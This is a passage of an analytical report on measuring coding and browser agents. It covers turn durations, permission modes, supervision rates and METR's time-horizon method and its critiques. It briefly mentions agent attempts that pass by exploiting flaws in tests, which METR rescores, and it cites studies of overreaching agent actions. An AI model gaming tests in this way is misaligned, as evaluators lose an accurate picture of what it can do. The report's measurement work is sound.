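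Someone could reach 71 hours in a day by keeping three agents busy almost around the clock. Starting nine agents in the evening and letting each run for just under eight hours would also do it, because Johnston and colleagues count a turn's full duration toward the day it begins. The percentiles also differ in that the 99th percentile for Codex is calculated across employees, while Anthropic's 99.9th percentile is calculated across turns.

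The daily total at the 99th percentile of OpenAI staff grew by nearly 88% after 7 April, which implies a starting total of about 38 hours. Lower percentiles grew by a larger percentage but fewer hours. Totals were much lower outside OpenAI, where the 99th percentile grew by roughly 25% among business account users and about 50% among personal account users. More requests, longer turns and more agents running at once could each produce this growth, and a daily total doesn't distinguish between them.

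Johnston and colleagues measured parallel use separately. They counted two agents as running at once if turns in different conversations overlapped for at least 30 seconds, and recorded the most agents each person had running at once in the week before 11 June. About 64% of personal users and 67% of business users never had two agents running at once that week. Among OpenAI employees, only 10.7% never did, and nearly 29% had five or more running at once at some point.

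A weekly peak can make parallel work look more common than it is, because someone who ran five agents for half a minute counts the same as someone who ran five all week. Even so, the gap between OpenAI and everyone else is very wide. OpenAI's staff can use as much AI as they want and share tips on using it, so the 71-hour figure is weak evidence about ordinary companies.

Anthropic says that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. According to a footnote, this counts the hours Claude Code was running, not the hours users spent at the keyboard. The average doesn't show how long each run lasts, since 20 hours could be 1,600 turns of 45 seconds or two overnight runs of ten hours. Anthropic also doesn't say whether two sessions running side by side for an hour count as one hour or two.

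The 20-hour figure is also a mean, which a few heavy users can raise, so comparing it with OpenAI's median of 2.5 hours a day can't show which company's users rely on agents more.

### Why the same work can take more or less time

A faster model shortens turns without changing how much freedom the user gives the agent. Anthropic notes that its Fast Mode makes Opus 4.6 produce output 2.5 times as fast. If the model writes for 10 minutes of a 15-minute turn and tests run for the other 5, Fast Mode would cut the writing to 4 minutes and the turn to 9. The run length would fall by 40%, even though the agent did the same work with the same independence.

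Agents also differ in how long they keep going. In a preliminary experiment for *AgentTime* (2026), researchers asked Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 to rebuild existing programs in a sandbox without internet access. Claude Code ran nearly five times as long on average (85 minutes, compared with 17.5 for Codex), but its programs passed only slightly more of the tests (65.1%, compared with 60.5%). Both agents got the same instructions, so users' trust can't explain the difference in running time. If many people switched from one product to the other, average turn length could change a great deal even if they supervised as before.

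Subagents can shorten a turn if they run at the same time. Three ten-minute searches take half an hour in sequence but ten minutes in parallel. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), a study of three coding agents on long tasks, found that subagents often don't run at the same time. Codex in particular created subagents early and frequently, yet in many of its runs no two were active together. The number of subagents therefore isn't enough to estimate how much time they saved.

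Slow commands have the opposite effect. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, describes a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for an iPhone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. Blahunka had another agent go through the logs and sort the time by activity:

| Activity | Minutes | Share of the night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests of the app's screens and buttons | 292 | 33% |
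| Checks and video recordings in a simulated iPhone | 287 | 33% |
| The model thinking and writing | 227 | 26% |
| Waiting for code review by other AI agents | 47 | 5% |
| Everything else | 30 | 3% |

If the screen tests and simulator checks had been instant, the same night's work would have taken about five hours. Blahunka expects about 10% of the hours to be in the wrong category, mostly because of mix-ups between the first two rows. The figures also come from one developer's project, and apps that need a simulated phone are unusually slow to test. An equally independent agent would have much shorter turns on a program whose tests run in seconds.

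Any later series of turn durations would have to account for the change that auto mode introduced in August 2026. Anthropic says that auto mode lets Claude work for longer stretches, but its announcement doesn't give turn durations. Turns should get longer because the agent stops less often to ask questions. But if the clock runs during permission prompts, removing those prompts would shorten some turns by eliminating the wait. Anthropic could clarify the effect by publishing durations for each permission mode, with the time spent waiting for people and for commands shown separately.

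### Runs that the figures leave out

Nearly all of these measurements cover interactive use, in which a person types a request and can respond to the result. Anthropic's turn series includes only interactive sessions, and Johnston and colleagues leave out turns that ran in a batch script. Anthropic's expertise study also excludes scripted runs, on the grounds that many of them come from automated tools with Claude Code built in, where there is no conversation with a user to measure.

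Some of these runs start whenever a project's code changes. Software teams use automated workflows, called continuous integration (CI), to test each change, and some now include a coding agent as a step. In *GHAgentCI* (2026), a dataset of such workflows on GitHub, an estimated 10% of repositories dropped their agent workflows within a month and 44% within a year, so more than half still had them after a year. Another 174 repositories removed them on the day they added them. The projects that kept their workflows may be running agents every day without adding any turns to a count of interactive use.

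Scripted runs may be the least supervised while they are in progress, because nobody needs to be there. They aren't necessarily the most dangerous, since a team can give the agent very narrow permissions and have a person review its changes before using them. Including scripted runs wouldn't necessarily raise the figures either. An agent that labels incoming bug reports might finish in 20 seconds, and thousands of those runs would lower the median even if a few others lasted all night.

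A turn is hard to define in some newer set-ups. In Blahunka's project, one Claude Code session acted as a manager that approved plans, started new agents and merged their work. If a log records the manager's instructions as user messages, the night will appear as many short turns, even though no person was giving those instructions. To measure time without human input, researchers would have to separate messages typed by people from those sent by other agents.

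Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely over many sessions and decide for themselves when to act. Timing a run from a human message until the agent finishes doesn't suit these agents, because they may act without a message and may never finish. A more useful measure would be how long the agent has been acting since a person last gave it instructions or checked its work. This would require records of when people review the results, which often happens outside the agent's own software.

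## Measuring browser, desktop and other non-coding agents

A coding agent mostly changes files that a developer can inspect, test and restore before anyone else uses them. A browser or desktop agent often works in a person's email, calendar or shopping accounts, where a mistake can affect other people straight away.

Suppose the developer with the online shop asks a browser agent to email every customer whose gift card failed. The agent opens the shop's order page, copies 12 addresses, writes a message and sends it. If three of the addresses are wrong, the developer can't take those emails back. If the agent missed four customers, no test fails, and the developer may not find out until one complains.

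An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake in *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive desktop tasks. It had to complete an insurance form from five supporting files, but it emailed the form after adding only two of them. Messages on the screen can also mislead an agent. After submitting the first invoice in an expense report, it may take "Invoice submitted successfully" as confirmation that the whole report is done.

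Tool calls are also harder to compare when an agent works through a screen. Adding a calendar appointment might take 15 clicks and keystrokes on screen, but only one call through a connector, which lets the agent use a service without operating its visual interface. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use a connected app instead of the browser when the app can do the job directly. Two people could therefore make the same request in ChatGPT and get very different tool-call counts.

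### When the agents stop for confirmation

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the browser extension has Manual, Auto and Skip modes, which work much like Claude Code's Manual, auto and bypass modes. Auto is the default in the newer version of the side panel.

In the older side panel's manual mode, Claude presents a plan listing the websites it will use, then works independently within that plan once the user approves it. In the newer panel's manual mode, Claude asks before each action unless the user allows everything on that website. The same task could therefore produce one or two approvals in the older panel and twenty in the newer one.

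Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes some limits that apply in every mode. Claude needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information into a website, and it asks before opening financial sites. It may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete emails. Sending an email is not on the list of actions that always need permission or the list of prohibited actions, so in Auto mode Claude can send a message in the user's name without asking. Anthropic advises users to stay close or return to Manual mode for tasks involving messages, money or important files. The guide is inconsistent about Skip mode, since it says that Claude never pauses to ask in that mode but also that some actions need permission in every mode.

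OpenAI has retired its browser agent, ChatGPT agent, which asked for confirmation before high-impact actions and required the user to watch it on certain sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Its replacement, ChatGPT Work, uses a browser on OpenAI's servers. By default it asks before using a website, but users can change this, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. At a login page it pauses while the user types the password into a form that the model can't see. It also asks before bookings and payments, according to a guide by the software company Spur.

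OpenAI added the login form to ChatGPT's cloud browser on 25 August 2026, Notebookcheck reported. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task stopped if the site required a login or a payment. Tasks can now continue past a login page, so the average run may have become longer that week even if users trusted the agent no more than before.

| Action | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT Work's cloud browser |
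| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening a website | Asks in Manual mode, and in any mode for financial sites | Asks by default |
| Logging in | Asks before entering sensitive information | Pauses while the user signs in |
| Buying something | Not allowed | Asks first |
| Sending a message | Asks in Manual mode; an automatic check reviews it in Auto | Follows the app's settings if it goes through a connected app |
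| Settings that remove prompts | Auto, Skip, or allowing everything on a site | A looser permission for the site or app |

Connected apps have their own permission settings, which OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* covers separately from website access. Companies can also build shared "workspace agents" in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, these agents need human approval by default for any action that changes something, but the agent's author can relax that rule. The setting is therefore a poor measure of the user's trust, because someone else may have chosen it.

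*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found that the agent in Comet, an AI browser from the AI search company Perplexity, ran on its own once started, without approval points like those in ChatGPT agent. But Perplexity's newer agent, Computer, asks for approval during some tasks, and the company has published data on how often.

### Early use of Comet's agent

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of queries from Comet's first three and a half months, July to October 2025. It counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in an outside application such as an email service. Web searches didn't count because they only retrieve information.

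Productivity tasks made up 36% of agentic queries, and learning and research 21%. The most common single task was help with course exercises (9%), followed by summarising research and editing documents (7% each). More than half of the queries were for personal use. Mistakes in much of this work would do little harm, but the same agent could also send emails and make purchases.

People who could use Comet from launch day made nine times as many agentic queries each as those who got access when it opened to everyone on 2 October. Most of that gap may be due to the first group having up to 15 weeks to make queries, while the second had three. If everyone had started on the first possible day, the weekly difference would be less than twofold. The first group also consisted of subscribers to a $200-a-month plan and people selected from a waiting list, who were probably keener than most.

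The study covers who used the agent, how often and for what, but not how long it worked. Its sample would also be a poor basis for counting steps, because Yang and colleagues excluded the rare queries that triggered more than one call to control the browser or use an outside application. A single call can presumably start a long series of clicks, but the exclusion still removes some of the most involved requests.

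### Running time and interruptions in Perplexity Computer

Perplexity released Computer in February 2026. It can run code, operate a browser, create files and act in outside services. Only about 14% of its queries concern software and IT. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared it with Perplexity's ordinary search product by finding people who had typed almost exactly the same opening request into both. They sampled 10,000 such pairs and kept only Computer sessions in which the agent did more than look things up.

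| Per session | Search | Computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean running time | 33 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Median running time | 14 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Mean number of user queries | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Sessions in which the product paused for the user | 0.8% | 38% |
| Sessions in which the user stopped it | 3.4% | 3.7% |

The 26 minutes is the total for the whole session, not the time Computer ran without human input. Dividing it by 5.3 queries gives about five minutes per query. That is far longer than Claude Code's median turn of 45 seconds, but it is a mean, and the sample excludes sessions in which Computer only answered a question, while Claude Code's median includes such turns.

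A few very long sessions have a large effect on the average. Yang and colleagues capped each session at three hours, and just under 5% exceeded the cap, some because of recurring jobs or system retries. Those sessions could account for up to 9 minutes of the 26-minute average. The measured time also runs from the user's message to the last response in the turn, so it may include time when Computer was waiting for someone to approve an action.

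A computer-use agent can run for a long time on a small task. In the *OSWorld 2.0* benchmark (2026), 44% of the tasks that a skilled person could finish in under half an hour were hard for agents, partly because the agents struggled to perceive and operate what was on the screen.

The study's averages also allow a rough estimate of the number of tool calls. Yang and colleagues estimate that the work takes 0.46 minutes per call with Computer and would take 2.66 minutes per call if a person did it by hand using Search. Dividing the average task times by these figures gives roughly 55 to 100 calls per session, or about 10 to 20 per query. The two calculations disagree, perhaps because they treat supervision time or the three-hour cap differently. Only 7.9% of sessions included calls to connected outside services, though those sessions averaged 15 such calls.

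Approval prompts appeared in 24% of Computer sessions and open questions in 17%. Even excluding approval prompts, sessions in which Computer paused to ask a question far outnumbered those in which users stopped it. Anthropic found the same pattern for Claude Code on complex tasks.

Yang and colleagues interpret the low rate of user stops as a sign that people trust the agent to finish, but as with Claude Code, users who don't stop the agent may not be watching. If each session with a stop had only one, users stopped fewer than 1% of queries, compared with interruptions in 5% to 9% of Claude Code turns. A Search user has seconds to press stop, while a Computer user has minutes, so nearly equal rates per session mean that Computer users stop the agent far less often per minute of work.

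Requests to verify or revise the output were also only slightly more common with Computer than with Search, making up 24.6% and 23.6% of follow-ups respectively in a subsample of 1,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues describe a shift towards verification, but the share of requests for verification alone was less than one percentage point higher with Computer. Users may have checked the results without typing anything.

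Users expressed dissatisfaction, such as a correction or complaint, after 10.8% of Computer's responses and 16.6% of Search's. This measure misses problems that people discover later, such as a wrong figure in a report. The matching method may also favour Computer, because someone who got a poor answer from Search might well have pasted the same question into Computer.

The study's headline saving is from 269 minutes to 36, which includes 26 minutes for Computer and 10 for human supervision. The researchers assumed, rather than measured, both the supervision time and the time each step would take by hand. Three of the four researchers work for Perplexity, as PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out, and the study tested no competing product.

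### Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study also covered agents that other companies build on its models. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from these companies' traffic through its programming interface (API), then used Claude to classify each call from its context, including the earlier conversation.

About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, so these percentages don't describe non-coding agents alone.

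The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes classified text written by a person as human involvement when nobody was steering the agent. For example, an agent that moderates an online forum reads messages from people who aren't supervising it. When Anthropic checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, so most of its errors raised the figure.

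Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound on human involvement, but the bound applies only to what appears in the requests. A company might have an employee check every letter an agent drafts before it goes out, and Anthropic would have no record of that review.

Claude found human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Classification errors could add to the gap, because Claude may mistakenly find human involvement more often on short tasks, where the person's request is close to the tool call, than on long ones, where hundreds of automatic steps may separate them.

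Although a low share of actions are irreversible, a larger share of tasks may include one. If an agent makes 49 harmless clicks and then emails the wrong customer, only 2% of its calls are irreversible, but its one task has ended in a mistake that nobody can undo. Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps, as coding agents do. And Anthropic can't always tell real actions from simulated ones, so some of the apparent emails and trades may be tests.

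Anthropic can't link API customers' requests into sessions, so it can't measure run length from the sample. One agent might make 100 calls without human input, while another makes one call after each of 100 messages. Both would be equally represented in a random sample of calls. The conversation attached to a call can show some of what came before it, but not how many calls the agent made afterwards.

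### Figures with no counterpart outside coding

Searches in December 2026 found no equivalents for several of the main coding-agent figures:

| Known for coding agents | Closest figure for other agents |
| --- | --- |
| Users approve 97% of permission prompts (Claude Code) | None found for real use |
| 25% of sessions start in bypass mode (Claude Code) | None found |
| Full auto-approve rises from 20% to over 40% of sessions with experience (Claude Code) | None found by experience; 76% of Computer sessions had no approval prompt |
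| Users interrupt 5% to 9% of turns (Claude Code) | Users stopped 3.7% of Computer sessions |
| A median turn of 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes (Claude Code) | A median of 9 minutes per Computer session; none found per turn |
| A median of 2 to 4 tool calls per prompt (several products) | A rough mean of 10 to 20 for Computer; no median found |
| Testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands | Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreaching actions in a simulation |

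The 76% in the third row isn't a rate of auto-approval, because some of those sessions may have involved nothing that needed permission.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, also notes that there is little evidence on how common action-taking agents are. Employers haven't always been able to collect this evidence themselves. OpenAI's compliance logs for the former ChatGPT agent included conversations but not individual actions, so a company could see that an employee had used the agent but couldn't count its clicks.

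Coding-agent data may already contain some of the missing evidence on non-coding work. Johnston and colleagues sorted Codex users by their most common kind of request and found that the number of non-developers was growing faster than the number of developers. The non-developers use Codex for tasks such as drafting documents and analysing spreadsheets. Codex's average run length could therefore change because office work makes up a growing share of its use, even if programmers use it as before.

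## Measuring the length of task an agent can complete

Measuring how much agents can do requires a test, because usage data only show how much people let them do. The best-known test comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure.

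### From timed experts to a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 test contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and an automatic check of the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do a task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours and a fourth gives up, it counts as a 2-hour task.
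2. An agent attempts the task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the test, and rescore them.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

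METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no usable human times, either because nobody tried them or because too few people succeeded (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

The curve is logistic, which means it has an S shape. For a task that takes a person time t, the agent's predicted chance of success is

`p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)`

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

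`t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)`

For 80%, this is `h × (1/4)^(1/β)`. Here are the predictions for two invented agents that both have a 50% horizon of 4 hours:

| Human time for the task | Agent A (β = 1) | Agent B (β = 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% |

Agent A's 80% horizon is 1 hour, while Agent B's is 24 minutes. Agent B is more likely than Agent A to finish a 16-hour task but less likely to finish a short one. The 50% horizon does not show this difference.

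METR also adjusts for tasks that resemble each other. It groups the 228 tasks into 79 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

### What the number means

A 4-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes a person, and not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write code in one go and need to look up less. A slow connection to the model would make a run longer without changing the horizon, as long as the agent finished within the test's limits. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they depend so much on the provider and the set-up.

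An agent that succeeds half the time overall can still succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of cases, all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result, whereas the fitted curves would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. An agent that fails a task is therefore less likely to succeed on another attempt than a 50% success rate suggests.

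A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes another problem and the next step depends on what the person has already tried. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide up the problems.

The human times come from people who are new to the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who would need longer than someone familiar with the code. If a developer who knows an online shop's code could add gift cards in one hour and a contractor would need three, METR would count it as a 3-hour task.

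### The series up to May 2026

METR has published two versions of its measurements. Version 1.0 used 170 tasks and version 1.1 uses 228, with 155 in both, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). If two agents were measured on different versions, a small difference between their results could come from the tasks rather than the agents.

| Agent | Published | Version | 50% horizon | Uncertainty range |
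| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 1.0 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 1.0 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | 1.1 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | 1.1 | 16 hours or more | – |

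Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. That corresponds to a β of about 0.6, so its curve was about as shallow as Agent B's. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimated from earlier results that the 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Agent A. The choice of success rate can therefore change the reported length tenfold, but it made almost no difference to the trend in METR's original data, where the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213.

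METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March 2026, it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty on steep curves that had made every agent's curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest agents, a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, so the correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The result shows that Mythos Preview could complete most of the tasks in the test, but gives little idea of how much longer a task it could complete.

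### The November 2026 update

METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from The Information's coverage, which Faisal (2026) cites in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

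A doubling time of 3.6 months would multiply the horizon by about ten in a year, compared with just over three for the seven-month doubling time in METR's original 2025 analysis. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original chart as four months, but that figure presumably refers to the chart's more recent models.

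If a work week is 40 hours, the new figure is more than three times Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the ratio is only a rough guide to progress since February. Still, the new figure makes some recent forecasts look cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By March, Cotra, who now works at METR, had decided that those forecasts were much too conservative.

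The update also included tasks that call for judgment, where no program can check the answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful when they scored them. Models did make some progress on this task, with METR rating newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

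METR had too few of these judgment tasks to estimate a separate doubling time for them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Faisal reports that the human times in the new set are also mostly estimates. A work-week horizon therefore depends heavily on how well people can guess the length of tasks that nobody has timed.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

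Some criticisms of time horizons concern the number of hours, and others concern how fast that number doubles. If METR's human completion times were all twice as long as they should be, an older agent with a measured horizon of 5 hours and a newer one with 10 would really have horizons of 2.5 and 5 hours, but the newer agent's horizon would still be twice as long. An error that affects only the longest tasks can also change the doubling rate, because the newest agents' results depend most on those tasks.

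When METR tested Opus 4.6, Version 1.1 had only 19 tasks estimated to take a human more than 8 hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few tasks, replacing two or three could noticeably change the result. According to a comment on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, Opus 4.5 succeeded on about a quarter of the 2-to-4-hour tasks and half of the 4-to-16-hour ones. Longer tasks probably aren't easier in general, so the results must depend heavily on which tasks are included at each length.

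METR tested how far other reasonable choices would move the results, in a research note from March 2026. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with more attention to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler's results are in the last two rows:

| Change or possible error | Effect on 50% horizons |
| --- | --- |
| A different selection of tasks | Often up to double or half |
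| A different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Private tasks only | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| No human time above 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Allowing for noise in the human times | About 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Including failed human attempts | 28–47% higher |
| Human times all too long or too short by the typical difference between people | 2.3 times lower or higher |

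The choice of curve matters partly because agents sometimes fail very easy tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without failures on short tasks to fit, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

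METR normally bases a task's length only on the times of people who complete it. If one person finishes a task in 3 hours and three others give up after 8, METR would count it as a 3-hour task, although most experts would need longer. Including the failed attempts raises the estimated length of such tasks, and so raises the time horizons of agents that can do them.

Noise in the human times tends to make the best agents seem able to complete longer tasks than they can. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include some that people happened to do slowly, or whose length an expert overestimated. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The average of several attempts is more accurate.

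These problems mainly affect the estimated horizons themselves rather than how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR hasn't published the data needed to test for another possible bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, the measured times for those tasks would be shorter than an ordinary expert would need. The newest agents' horizons would then be too low, and the true growth would be faster than METR's chart suggests.

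The trend over a few months is much less certain than the trend over several years. On private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 12 hours. If GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 stayed the same, the lower figure would lengthen the doubling time since then only from about 4.7 months to 5.2. Measured from Opus 4.5's roughly five hours, 2.5 months earlier, the doubling time would rise from two months to nearly five. A sudden acceleration after one new model may therefore depend on a handful of tasks. Most of the difference here came from RE-Bench, a group of five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

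### Whether twice as long means harder

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a spline, a curve whose steepness can vary, and estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it.

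The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Outside that range, the relationship was close to METR's straight line. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

On all 12 measures, the reanalysis predicted results on task families left out of the fitting better than a version of METR's method did. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of those the new estimate fell outside METR's 95% confidence interval. The reanalysis therefore changes the estimated horizons mostly for older models, and gives much less evidence on whether Opus 4.6's horizon should be 12 hours.

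Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's series. But the flat stretch affects what the growth means, because while the best models were passing through it, their horizons could grow quickly with only a modest gain in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that beyond 30 hours there could be another stretch where difficulty rises very little, or unusually steeply, with task length. If a 100-hour task were hardly more difficult for AI than a 30-hour one, perhaps because it involved more of the same work, a slightly better model could more than triple its horizon. METR's November tasks extend into this range, so the 3.6-month doubling time needs to be checked for this effect too.

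The method can also fail outside software. When METR tried it on questions about videos, the time humans took was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed, so a time horizon means little there. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to maths problems and found it useful for ranking models, but called the logistic curve a convenient form rather than a description of how the models' reasoning fails.

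### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's main tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, unlike much of a developer's work. To make an online shop's checkout less confusing, for instance, a developer needs to know what customers find confusing and what the team has already tried. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents scored substantially lower when METR judged the whole result instead of using an automatic check.

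*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. OpenAI likewise reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its staff give them than on METR's original tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's time horizons with horizons estimated from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. In the company data, the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

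Those longer horizons are predictions from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than METR measurements, so errors in the conversion add to the gap. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, Agent A's 80% horizon would fall from 1 hour to 15 minutes, because it would need to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. Its 50% horizon would fall only from 4 hours to about 2.8. Impossible tasks therefore have an especially large effect on comparisons of 80% horizons, though they would have to be common to explain a 33-fold gap.

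Agents clearly have shorter time horizons on messy work, but it is less certain whether those horizons also grow more slowly. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would predict. The data cover only four months at one company, and staff may have given better agents messier work, which would hold the figure down. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives another reason to expect slower progress outside METR's tasks. The acceleration it found was concentrated in programming and maths, where AI companies can check answers automatically and train models on the results. But METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, although the lengths of the horizons differed widely.

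Agents can also do better than their horizons suggest when the goal is very precise. Cotra points to agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run). These projects would take a person weeks or months, and the results were imperfect but better than most people would expect from a 12-hour horizon. A compiler has an exact specification and can be tested on thousands of existing programs, so an agent can find many of its own mistakes without asking anyone.

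## Comparing run length with task length

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic compared its own measurements with METR's. Only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, while METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly five hours. Anthropic took this gap as a sign of a deployment overhang, meaning that agents could handle more independence than people give them.

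Anthropic's researchers warn in a footnote that the two figures have different units, since METR's hours measure how difficult a task is and Anthropic's minutes measure how long the agent ran. They write that they don't try to reason across the two, and that they made the comparison to explain why their numbers are so much lower than METR's. They are less careful in the main text, where they write that the two kinds of measurement together suggest that people's use of agents lags behind what agents can do.

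Anthropic also bases the claim on two findings that don't involve METR. The longest turns grew smoothly even as new models came out, and Anthropic's own staff intervened less often while Claude succeeded at more of their hardest tasks. But neither finding shows how much ability goes unused. Anthropic lists improvements to Claude Code itself among the possible reasons for the smooth growth. If Claude Code got steadily better at keeping the model on task, the agent's ability rose smoothly too, and users may have been giving it about as much as it could handle all along.

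### Converting agent time into human time

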